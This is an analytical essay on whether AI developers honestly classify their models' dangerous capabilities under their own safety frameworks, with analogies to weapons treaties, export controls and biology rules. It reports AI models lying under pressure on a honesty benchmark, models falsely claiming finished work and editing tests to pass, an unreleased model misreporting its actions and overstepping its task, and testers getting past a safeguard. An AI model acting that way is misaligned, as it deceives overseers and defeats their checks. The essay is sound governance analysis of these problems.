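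A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this to suggest that Deep Think had been running on "an entirely new model" since the update, and that people had used it for seven days while Google pointed to an assessment of its predecessor. Mowshowitz, writing before the card appeared, called the lack of any safety discussion at the launch "rather unacceptable". Google DeepMind had published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

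Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) supports only part of this. It reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", so the company evidently thought by then that the mode deserved one. But the card also describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so "entirely new" is an overstatement, and it does not identify the model behind the previous week's update. Gallagher also compares Deep Think's scores with those of the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, which is not quite fair because some of the gap may come from the extra reasoning time. Even so, an almost threefold rise would be hard to call immaterial, especially as Google lists reasoning among the abilities it measures when deciding whether a model needs a new assessment.

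The rule that Gallagher quotes is about assessing a model, and Google could have assessed the new Deep Think without publishing anything. A full evaluation takes time, so the one in the February card probably began before the 19th and perhaps before the 12th. In that case, Google may have followed its rule and only published the results late. Nobody outside Google could tell, because the spokesperson did not say what the additional evaluations were or when they took place.

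The eventual results mostly supported the old classification. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels. On a set of AI research tasks, it scored 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. Its performance on these tasks was still below the alert level. In cybersecurity, Deep Think was no more capable than the ordinary mode, despite the large gain in puzzle solving, and did considerably worse once Google allowed for its higher running costs.

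If a model stays below an alert level, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert level for cybersecurity, so Google could no longer make that assumption for cybersecurity, and a stronger version needed new tests.

On 17 April, Google DeepMind changed its rule for when a later version of a model needs a full assessment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a material increase in performance now requires one only if Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The earlier framework mentioned this consideration only to explain the rule. The company may run lighter tests to help it decide.

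There is a good case for the change, since many improvements have no bearing on weapons or hacking and fully assessing each one would waste effort. But people outside Google can't check what it believes, as they can a benchmark score. If the new rule had been in force in February, the Midas Project could not have based a complaint on the puzzle scores alone. There is no sign that the dispute prompted the change. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* rates the new version as better overall but notes that it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

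### xAI's limit on lying

The earliest of the four disputes was about how a model behaved rather than what it could do. By Gallagher's account, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

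If a model exceeds a limit on how often it lies, the obvious remedy is to train it to lie less, whereas a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can keep the capability and add safeguards. A limit on behaviour is also unusually easy to apply if it is a single figure that the company fixed in advance. Here, 71.9 was clearly above the limit of 50, so the dispute was entirely about the limit's scope.

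xAI had something of a case. A benchmark built around conversation may reveal little about a tool that mostly edits programs. OpenAI took a similar view of some tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, which checked for prohibited content in conversations, and wrote that they did not reflect the real risks of a coding model. It ran them and published the results anyway.

Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts on a computer than when it only talks. This seems right, and dishonesty is a practical problem in coding too. One user quoted by Mowshowitz complained that GPT-5.3-Codex, like other models, would lie about finishing its work and change tests to make them pass. If xAI thought coding models needed a different benchmark, it could have written one into the framework. According to Gallagher, the limit was clear, and xAI made the exception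 for coding when it already had a model that needed it.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher describes as having an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". She must mean a dishonesty rate, since the limit was on lying. If so, the model passed, but by less than the test could reliably measure. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, for example, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about

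1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or three percentage points either way. A model that scores 49 per cent might really lie 52 per cent of the time. A company that wanted to be confident of staying under 50 per cent on such a test would need a score of about 47 or less.

### Nobody to rule on them

Several outside bodies had access to GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, but none was responsible for deciding whether misalignment safeguards were due. Irregular and Apollo tested a near-final version, and the American and British governments' AI institutes had early access. The British testers took about ten hours to develop a general method of getting past one of the main safeguards, using a single message and repeated attempts. OpenAI's own committee and managers decided whether misalignment safeguards were due, and Gallagher notes that no independent body existed to resolve a dispute over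 such a decision before a model shipped. California's attorney general could act afterwards, but the office would not confirm to Nolan whether it was investigating.

An arbiter would have found some of these disputes much easier to settle than others. A competent outsider needs little more than the text to decide whether "in conjunction with" limits a duty, or whether a limit on lying covers coding models, and could do so before the model is finished. They would need the company's test results, and probably access to the model, to decide whether Gemini's old assessment still held in February or whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Judging the July attack would have required both a ruling on the wording and the company's logs.

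Each company took the position that was least burdensome to it, but the evidence doesn't establish that they acted in bad faith. People often read an unclear rule in their own favour without meaning to, and OpenAI pointed out the ambiguous wording in its own system card, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the problem. Mowshowitz, who was convinced that OpenAI had broken its framework, remarked that enforcing the law here would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. Gallagher blames an arrangement in which companies write rules and then judge their own compliance, and does not accuse anybody of negligence.

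These four disputes are also a biased sample, because watchdogs have reason to complain only when a company reads its rules leniently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although it could have used the same evidence to argue against doing so. Mowshowitz praised that decision, and the Midas Project did not complain about it. Measuring how often companies favour themselves would require a list of all their borderline decisions, including the strict ones, and only the companies can currently compile one.

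## Whether a developer has reason to classify honestly

The four disputes cannot settle whether developers generally favour themselves, because outsiders hear of so few borderline decisions. Another approach is to work out what a developer gains or loses by classifying its model honestly. A sceptic might start from four premises:

1. It is expensive for a developer to declare that its model has reached a threshold.
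2. The developer controls most of the evidence.
3. The criteria leave room for judgement.
4. Outsiders seldom discover a wrong classification.

If these are true, classifications will lean towards "not dangerous", even if nobody lies. Suppose a company's staff would put the chance that a model is dangerous at 30 per cent if they had no stake in the answer. Along the way they make four judgement calls, such as whether to discount an odd result or spend another week on elicitation. Each time they lean slightly towards the company, which cuts the odds of danger by a fifth:

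odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.18, which means a chance of about 15%

Their estimate has halved, though a reviewer might find each of the four decisions reasonable.

### How well the premises hold up

The cost of declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on the threshold. Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, but declaring that it had crossed a higher threshold would have cost far more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required, at minimum, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Declaring is therefore most expensive when the developer does not yet know how to provide the required safeguards.

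The developer controls most of the evidence before release, but its employees see some of it too. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to share summaries of the reports behind each classification with ordinary staff, and in its 2026 policy it promises to share the full final versions. A company that slanted its results would have to rely on many people keeping quiet. After release, customers can run their own tests, so the company has the most control over evidence about models it uses only internally.

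The criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. At Anthropic, two people make that judgement, and one is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success. In February 2026 they had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic determined that it could not, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway, so it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

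It is much harder to say how often outsiders discover errors, since nobody seems to have counted. Some errors came to light because the company reported them. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and that it had finished one round of testing three days late. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders could hardly have found them without the disclosure.

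The chance of discovery probably also varies by subject. If a public model can write exploits, thousands of security researchers could notice. Far fewer people can safely and lawfully check whether a model helps with biological weapons. The sceptic's fourth premise is therefore plausible for biology and for models that stay inside the company, but doubtful for cybersecurity.

### What it takes to make honesty pay

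A simple model shows how the premises fit together. Take a developer that knows its model has reached a threshold and cares only about money. Let C be the cost of declaring this, p the chance that somebody discovers the truth if the developer conceals it, and L what the developer then loses. It declares only if

C < p × L

Suppose declaring a dangerous capability would cost a developer $500 million in delayed sales and extra safeguards, and an undeclared capability has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. The developer will declare it only if discovery would cost more than $5 billion. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which adds only $100,000 to the expected loss from concealment, too little to affect the decision.

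Vague criteria reduce p, because a company with a loosely worded threshold can often say that it read the evidence differently in good faith. An outsider has to show both that the model has the capability and that the company should have known. If the chance of the first is 40 per cent, and the chance of the second given the first is 25 per cent, p is 10 per cent, as in the example.

| Cost of declaring | Chance of discovery | Loss needed to make declaring worthwhile |
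|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | More than $5 billion |
| $500 million | 50% | More than $1 billion |
| $50 million | 10% | More than $500 million |

Going by the table, there are three ways to encourage honesty: raise the chance of discovery, raise the penalty, or make declaring cheaper. All the figures are invented, and a real company could not calculate p or L with confidence. It might also care about things other than money.

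### Provable claims and cheap talk

Readers of a system card know that the company has an interest in the result, and they can allow for it. Economists have found that how much a reader can learn from an interested party depends mainly on whether that party can prove its claims.

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), examined sellers who can prove their claims but may also stay silent. Suppose five developers each have a test report that scores their model's safety from 1 to 5, and each model has a different score. They cannot forge a report, and customers pay more for models they believe to be safer. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average score of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The unpublished scores now average 2, so the developer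 with 3 publishes as well. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes, and customers correctly infer from the last developer's silence that its model scored 1.

This works only if customers know that every developer has a report. If half of all developers had never run the test, regardless of how safe their models were, customers could not treat silence as an admission. They would expect a silent model to score about 2.6, so developers with scores of 1 or 2 could stay silent and be mistaken for developers with nothing to publish.

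Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) examines claims that nobody can prove, which economists call cheap talk. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the figure. The government wants precautions that match the danger, while the developer wants them 10 points weaker. If the government believed exact figures, the developer would report a danger of 60 as 50. The government would realise this and stop believing exact figures.

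Two vague messages can still be credible. The developer says "lower" if the danger is below 70 and "higher" if it is above. The government responds with precautions of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 70, the developer wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it gains nothing by switching. It prefers 35 if the danger is below 70 and 85 if it is above, so it tells the truth in both cases. But the reassuring message, "lower", covers 70 per cent of the range. If the developer wanted precautions 25 or more points weaker than the government did, it would always say "lower", and the government would learn nothing.

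A system card contains both kinds of claim. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by letting other people use it, so the coding scores resemble the test reports in the first example. Readers can reasonably be suspicious if a company leaves out a benchmark that all its competitors report. But a developer cannot prove in the same way that a model lacks an ability, because readers do not see how hard the testers tried to elicit it. A developer may also have an innocent reason for not reporting a dangerous capability, such as keeping details from attackers.

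A rule-out is therefore mostly an unverifiable claim that a developer could make just as easily if it were false. It still carries some information, because developers want to avoid a catastrophe as much as the public does, but "below the threshold" is likely to cover some models that a disinterested judge would put above it. If an outsider saw the tests and could vouch for them, the rule-out would be closer to a provable claim.

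### Testimony from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about these incentives comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewriting of its policy. He says he is speaking for himself, not for the company.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross two high thresholds within about two years: substantially helping a state's weapons programme and dramatically accelerating AI research. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect its models against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

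He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, and also to declare that the company's safeguards were on track to be strong enough. A company can therefore classify its model strictly and still favour itself when it judges whether its safeguards will be strong enough.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is fairly credible because it embarrasses his employer, although it also supports the change he had spent about a year arguing for. His view that the company resisted the pressure is weaker evidence, because he advised on the policy while the company was making those decisions. Reasonable calls can also add up to a skewed result, as when the staff in the invented example made four of them and still halved their estimate. An outsider would need to see Anthropic's close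 decisions together to find out whether they were skewed in the same way.

Karnofsky's experience with ASL-3 was better. The requirement to make models resist jailbreaks was demanding but achievable, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far without it. Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped. When employees later proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This burden is small but applies to every change, whereas a pause could be so burdensome that it distorts the decision to declare a dangerous capability.

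### Cutting the cost of a declaration

Anthropic responded by making it less burdensome to declare that a model had dangerous capabilities. Its 2025 policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them, even through interim measures, the company would withdraw the model, and it would pause the training of equally capable models until its security was ready.

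Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that every developer of a model that greatly accelerates research make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if others ignore it. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

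The new policy requires Anthropic to delay development or deployment in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause in other circumstances.

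Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must discuss whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in these reports because an alarming conclusion no longer triggers such severe consequences. In the simple model, this reduces C. If declaring costs $50 million instead of $500 million, a possible loss of just over $500 million is enough to make declaring worthwhile.

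Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that they first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but became more positive after examining the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then invoked the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop the promise openly. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

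They still have substantial worries. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly.

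Other critics argue that Anthropic removed the distortion by removing the commitment itself. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new policy is a commitment. This goes too far, since Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz also passes on a sharper objection from another commentator, that a company's experiment in self-governance has failed if it does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause. He gives Anthropic some credit for noticing this.

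The objection is right about the old arrangement. Karnofsky describes a company whose promises made it harder to assess its own models. But Anthropic could instead have dealt with the conflict of interest by keeping the consequence and letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic replied to a similar suggestion, for regular outside review, that there were no well-established organisations to do the work. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment from Anthropic to work with such organisations would help create them.

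Version 3.0 also leaves some of the old incentive in place, because a declaration still has the heaviest consequences for the most powerful models. Both situations that require a delay involve a "highly capable" model, as does the requirement for an outside review. Anthropic decides whether its model meets that description. For now, the test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

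The new test also replaced AI R&D-4, the lower threshold that Anthropic had found hard to rule out for Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier, so Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its next model could replace a junior researcher. The timing may be a coincidence, because Karnofsky had been pressing for changes for about a year. The policy also has a new threshold for sabotage that covers some of the same risks.

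### A model that OpenAI held back

If developers acted only on the incentives in the simple model, they would rarely declare a threshold reached. Yet Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that it needed them, and OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI also gave up a release planned for the following month.

The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It did not always report its actions accurately, sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and could use outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026)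 quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that wrote better than the existing version and was less likely to stop before finishing a job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. The company announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to admit that a product had failed.

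However, this case is only indirect evidence about capability thresholds. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, and did not announce that the model had reached a new level of dangerous ability. An assistant that misreports its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back. The company could keep selling the earlier Astra, and it planned to keep refining the underlying model for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Holding the model back therefore probably hurt the company much less than a long pause would have. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the model fell short, because the reports do not identify the two evaluations or the scores OpenAI required.

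### Why a developer might declare anyway

Damage to a company's reputation can make L far larger than any fine. A hypothetical company worth $600 billion would lose $6 billion if the discovery that it had hidden a dangerous capability cut its value by 1 per cent. That is enough to make declaring worthwhile in the original example. Reputation matters more when a company is already under scrutiny. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, Florida's attorney general was suing the company, and OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. It might have made a different decision with less scrutiny.

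Legal liability is a less reliable incentive. A company that conceals a danger risks heavy damages if somebody is hurt. But if it declares the danger and sells the model anyway, it gives a future plaintiff written proof that it knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not investigate too closely. Liability encourages honesty only if courts also punish companies for failing to investigate.

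Employees make concealment riskier, because any of them might report it. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections help most when the company has clearly broken a rule, because an employee who only disagrees with a close judgement has much less to report.

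Some of the people who make these decisions also want to prevent harm, which the simple model ignores. Suppose that concealing the danger adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs other people $100 billion, an expected harm of $1 billion. If q is that chance, H the harm and w the weight that the company gives to other people's losses compared with its own, it declares if

C < p × L + w × q × H

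If C is $500 million, p is 10 per cent and L is $1 billion, the company's expected loss from discovery is only $100 million. The company will still declare if it cares more than 40 per cent as much about other people's losses as about its own.

However, sincere beliefs about safety can also discourage a developer from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic originally hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, as it explains in its announcement of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky no longer expects this to work well. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. After Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards, more than nine months of further work, including a large trial, still produced no compelling evidence of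 high risk. He thinks that if a company paused in such circumstances, people would mostly see it as crying wolf, and some competitors would see an opportunity. Somebody who believes this, and also believes that their company is the most careful one, can sincerely conclude that a costly declaration would make the world less safe.

### Whether declaring danger is advertising

Some sceptics make the opposite charge, that developers exaggerate the danger of their models because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Developers could well benefit from this, since a company that says its model can break into well-defended systems is also telling security firms, investors and governments that the model is worth paying for. In the simple model, this benefit reduces C, and if it is large enough, the company gains by declaring even when it has little evidence. Sam Altman's announcement that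 GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High fits this charge, because it omitted the caveat that OpenAI had no definitive evidence.

The advertising motive should be strongest for abilities that customers want to buy, such as cybersecurity, where the same skill helps defenders find flaws. It should be weaker for biological weapons and weaker still for sabotage, since no customer wants an assistant that might work against them. Anthropic's 2025 decision on Opus 4 concerned help with weapons, so it is hard to explain as marketing, although it may have suggested to some buyers that the model was good at science. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to explain as marketing, because OpenAI told customers that the model was less truthful about its own work than the one they already had.

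The two biases may therefore affect different fields, with too many declarations in cybersecurity and too few in biology or automated research, in which case they would not cancel out. Companies also have less burdensome ways to advertise. OpenAI could have published Astra's hacking scores without the Critical label, and would then have had less reason to pause internal work or use extra computing power for monitoring. By contrast, when it released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it was selling a specialised hacking model to approved security professionals, so the Critical rating probably did the company little harm and may have helped sales. The August finding on Astra is better evidence that OpenAI will classify a model strictly when doing so is burdensome.

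## Other fields where the regulated party applies the criteria

Governments have faced the same conflict of interest in other fields. They have written general criteria for dangerous germs, chemicals, exports, experiments and loans, and have let regulated parties, who would rather avoid the rules, make the first decision on each case. Some of these arrangements are decades old, so there has been time to compare what the regulated parties declared with what they had done.

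### Germs and chemicals

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, governments promise never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The wording, given on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, expressly allows protective work. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, even though the same flask could serve for either. The treaty has no inspectorate, and each of the 189 member states that UNODA counts decides whether its own laboratories comply. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto, but none did so until 2022.

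The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was one of the three governments that keep the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence doubted this but had no right to inspect the plant, and some eminent Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

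From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added some verification by requiring them to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The talks then collapsed. The concern about cheating had some merit, because a fermenter can make vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and staff can clean it before an inspector arrives.

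The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses nearly the same criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a government intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. But governments must declare factories that make or use certain listed chemicals above set amounts, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, though apparently none ever has.

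The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals make routine inspection possible, since an inspector can compare a declared tonnage with what is in the tanks. The treaty's general criterion covers whatever the lists omit. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Novichoks were not on the lists, but using one as a weapon already breached the treaty. Members added them to the lists the next year.

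In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, but that total excludes any weapons they did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its account, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out chemical attacks after Syria joined. Inspection did not stop Syria from cheating, but it produced evidence within a few years, whereas in the Soviet case outsiders had to wait for a defector.

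Inspections alone don't explain the difference between the two treaties. A chemical arsenal needs tonnes of material and large factories, while a biological one can be regrown from a vial. The chemical treaty also came at the end of the Cold War, when Moscow was more willing to admit inspectors, and large chemical companies supported it. Nobody knows how many breaches of either treaty remain secret. The two treaties are decent evidence that a criterion based on purpose can be checked if governments add lists, declarations and a right of entry, but weaker evidence that these additions would work as well for biological weapons.

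AI models resemble germs more than chemicals in this respect, because a stolen or hidden copy takes up little space. The treaty criterion, however, is closer to a usage policy than to a capability threshold, because it depends on intent. Testers can check whether a model is able to design a weapon without establishing its owner's motive. The Soviet Union was also a sovereign state that deliberately built weapons and could refuse all inspectors, whereas an AI company is subject to its own country's courts and its worst likely fault is judging its model too leniently.

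### Exports

An American company that wants to sell a machine tool abroad usually decides for itself whether it needs a licence. It compares the machine with the Commerce Department's control list, which describes goods mostly by technical features such as accuracy or speed. It then considers the destination, the buyer and the likely use. If unsure, it can ask the department for an official classification. It must keep its records for five years.

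The department can fine a company for each violation, up to a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar the company from exporting. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. A company that reports its own mistake can expect more lenient treatment.

Nobody checks most of these classifications before the goods leave, and this is defensible because the evidence lasts. A machine tool is as accurate two years later as on the day of sale, and an investigator can measure another one of the same model. Invoices show who bought it. A wrong shipment can do serious harm, but the harm is usually limited, and the government can stop later shipments. Most exporters also risk losing years of future trade if they are caught misclassifying goods.

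In 2020, the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei of certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. The hard-drive maker Seagate concluded that its drives fell outside the rule and kept selling to Huawei into 2021. Its two main rivals read the rule more cautiously and stopped. In April 2023, the Commerce Department fined Seagate $300 million, more than twice what the department estimated the company had earned from the sales. Seagate said it had believed it was complying.

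Even that fine might not deter a company that cares only about profit. If a company keeps its profit from a violation and pays a fine of twice that amount when caught, it can expect to gain from breaking the rule whenever it thinks the chance of being caught is below 50 per cent. Seagate was quite likely to be caught, since its competitors had every reason to notice who was still supplying Huawei. A small exporter that misdescribes a specialised valve is much less likely to be caught, and it is hard to know how many do this.

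Precise technical criteria also encourage companies to design products that fall just outside them. In October 2022 the department restricted AI chips that combined high processing power with a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed to 400. Selling it was legal, and outsiders could easily check the classification. The department decided that the criterion was no longer a good measure of the danger and rewrote it a year after the original restriction.

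Checking classifications after the fact would suit AI less well than exports. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, as an exporter can keep a sample, so investigators could test it again later. But they would use better elicitation than the developer had, and might find an ability that nobody could reasonably have found when the model was classified. The harm from a mistake is also harder to limit. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies by the time anyone discovers the mistake. An official ruling on request, before release, would transfer to AI more easily than the rest of the system, if officials had the expertise to give one.

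### Dangerous biology experiments

American policy on dual-use biology relies mainly on researchers to recognise when their own work fits a description. The modern rules followed a controversy in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the government told its agencies to look for research that combined any of 15 listed germs and toxins with any of seven kinds of effect, such as making a germ easier to transmit. In 2014 it extended this duty to universities and other institutions. Institutions would have to certify their own compliance when they sought funding (Federal Register, 2014).

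Also in 2014, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. It lifted the pause in 2017 and created a review panel in the health department for work likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic germ. The panel depended on the funding agencies to send it projects. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

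That small number could mean that very few experiments met the criterion, or that agencies failed to refer the ones that did. Critics point to bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund and that never went to the panel. NIH had decided that the work was not reasonably expected to create such a germ, but *Reason* argues that it should have gone to the panel. The panel could not correct a mistake about a project it never saw, and outsiders had no list of the projects that NIH had considered but not referred.

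In 2022, Boston University and an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) interpreted the same policy differently. Researchers at the university had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and reported that the resulting virus killed 80 per cent of infected mice. The NIH official said the university should have told the agency about the work beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to do so because it had paid for the experiments itself.

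These cases suggest that institutions apply the criteria inconsistently, but they don't show how often, because people heard of them for being alarming. The rest of the published evidence is also mostly disputes and complaints. A better test would give the same proposals to a dozen institutions and count how often they disagreed.

A broader policy issued in 2024 would have combined the separate rules for dual-use and pandemic research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the policy and suspending federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

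The replacement took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls in this class if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a germ more transmissible and changing which species it infects. Work that only might have such a result is "potential" dangerous research, which agencies may fund after an outside review.

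The new criterion is no longer tied to a list of germs. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move to an approach centred on the research's possible consequences. Researchers can no longer escape review by choosing an unlisted virus, but they have to make a harder forecast about what their work could lead to. An outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which could mean 1 per cent to one virologist and 10 per cent to another. The threshold is therefore unclear, although ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the result "a single, clear standard".

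The checks on the researcher's answer are much stronger than before, at least on paper. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. An official at the institution certifies that the proposal is accurate, and the funding agency looks for dangerous work that both missed. A new independent body reviews the potentially dangerous projects. It may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative statements each year, chosen at random, which the old panel most obviously lacked.

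A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The government also made compliance a condition of payment for the purposes of the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from someone who lies to obtain federal money. A whistleblower can bring the case and share the proceeds.

Take an invented laboratory that receives $1 million a year in federal grants, so that a five-year ban would cost it $5 million. If the auditors check a quarter of all negative statements and always recognise a false one, then

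expected loss from a false statement = 0.25 × $5 million = $1.25 million

If they check only 2 per cent, the figure is $100,000. The policy allows either rate, because 25 per cent is a maximum. The penalties also do little about honest misreadings, which were central to the earlier disputes.

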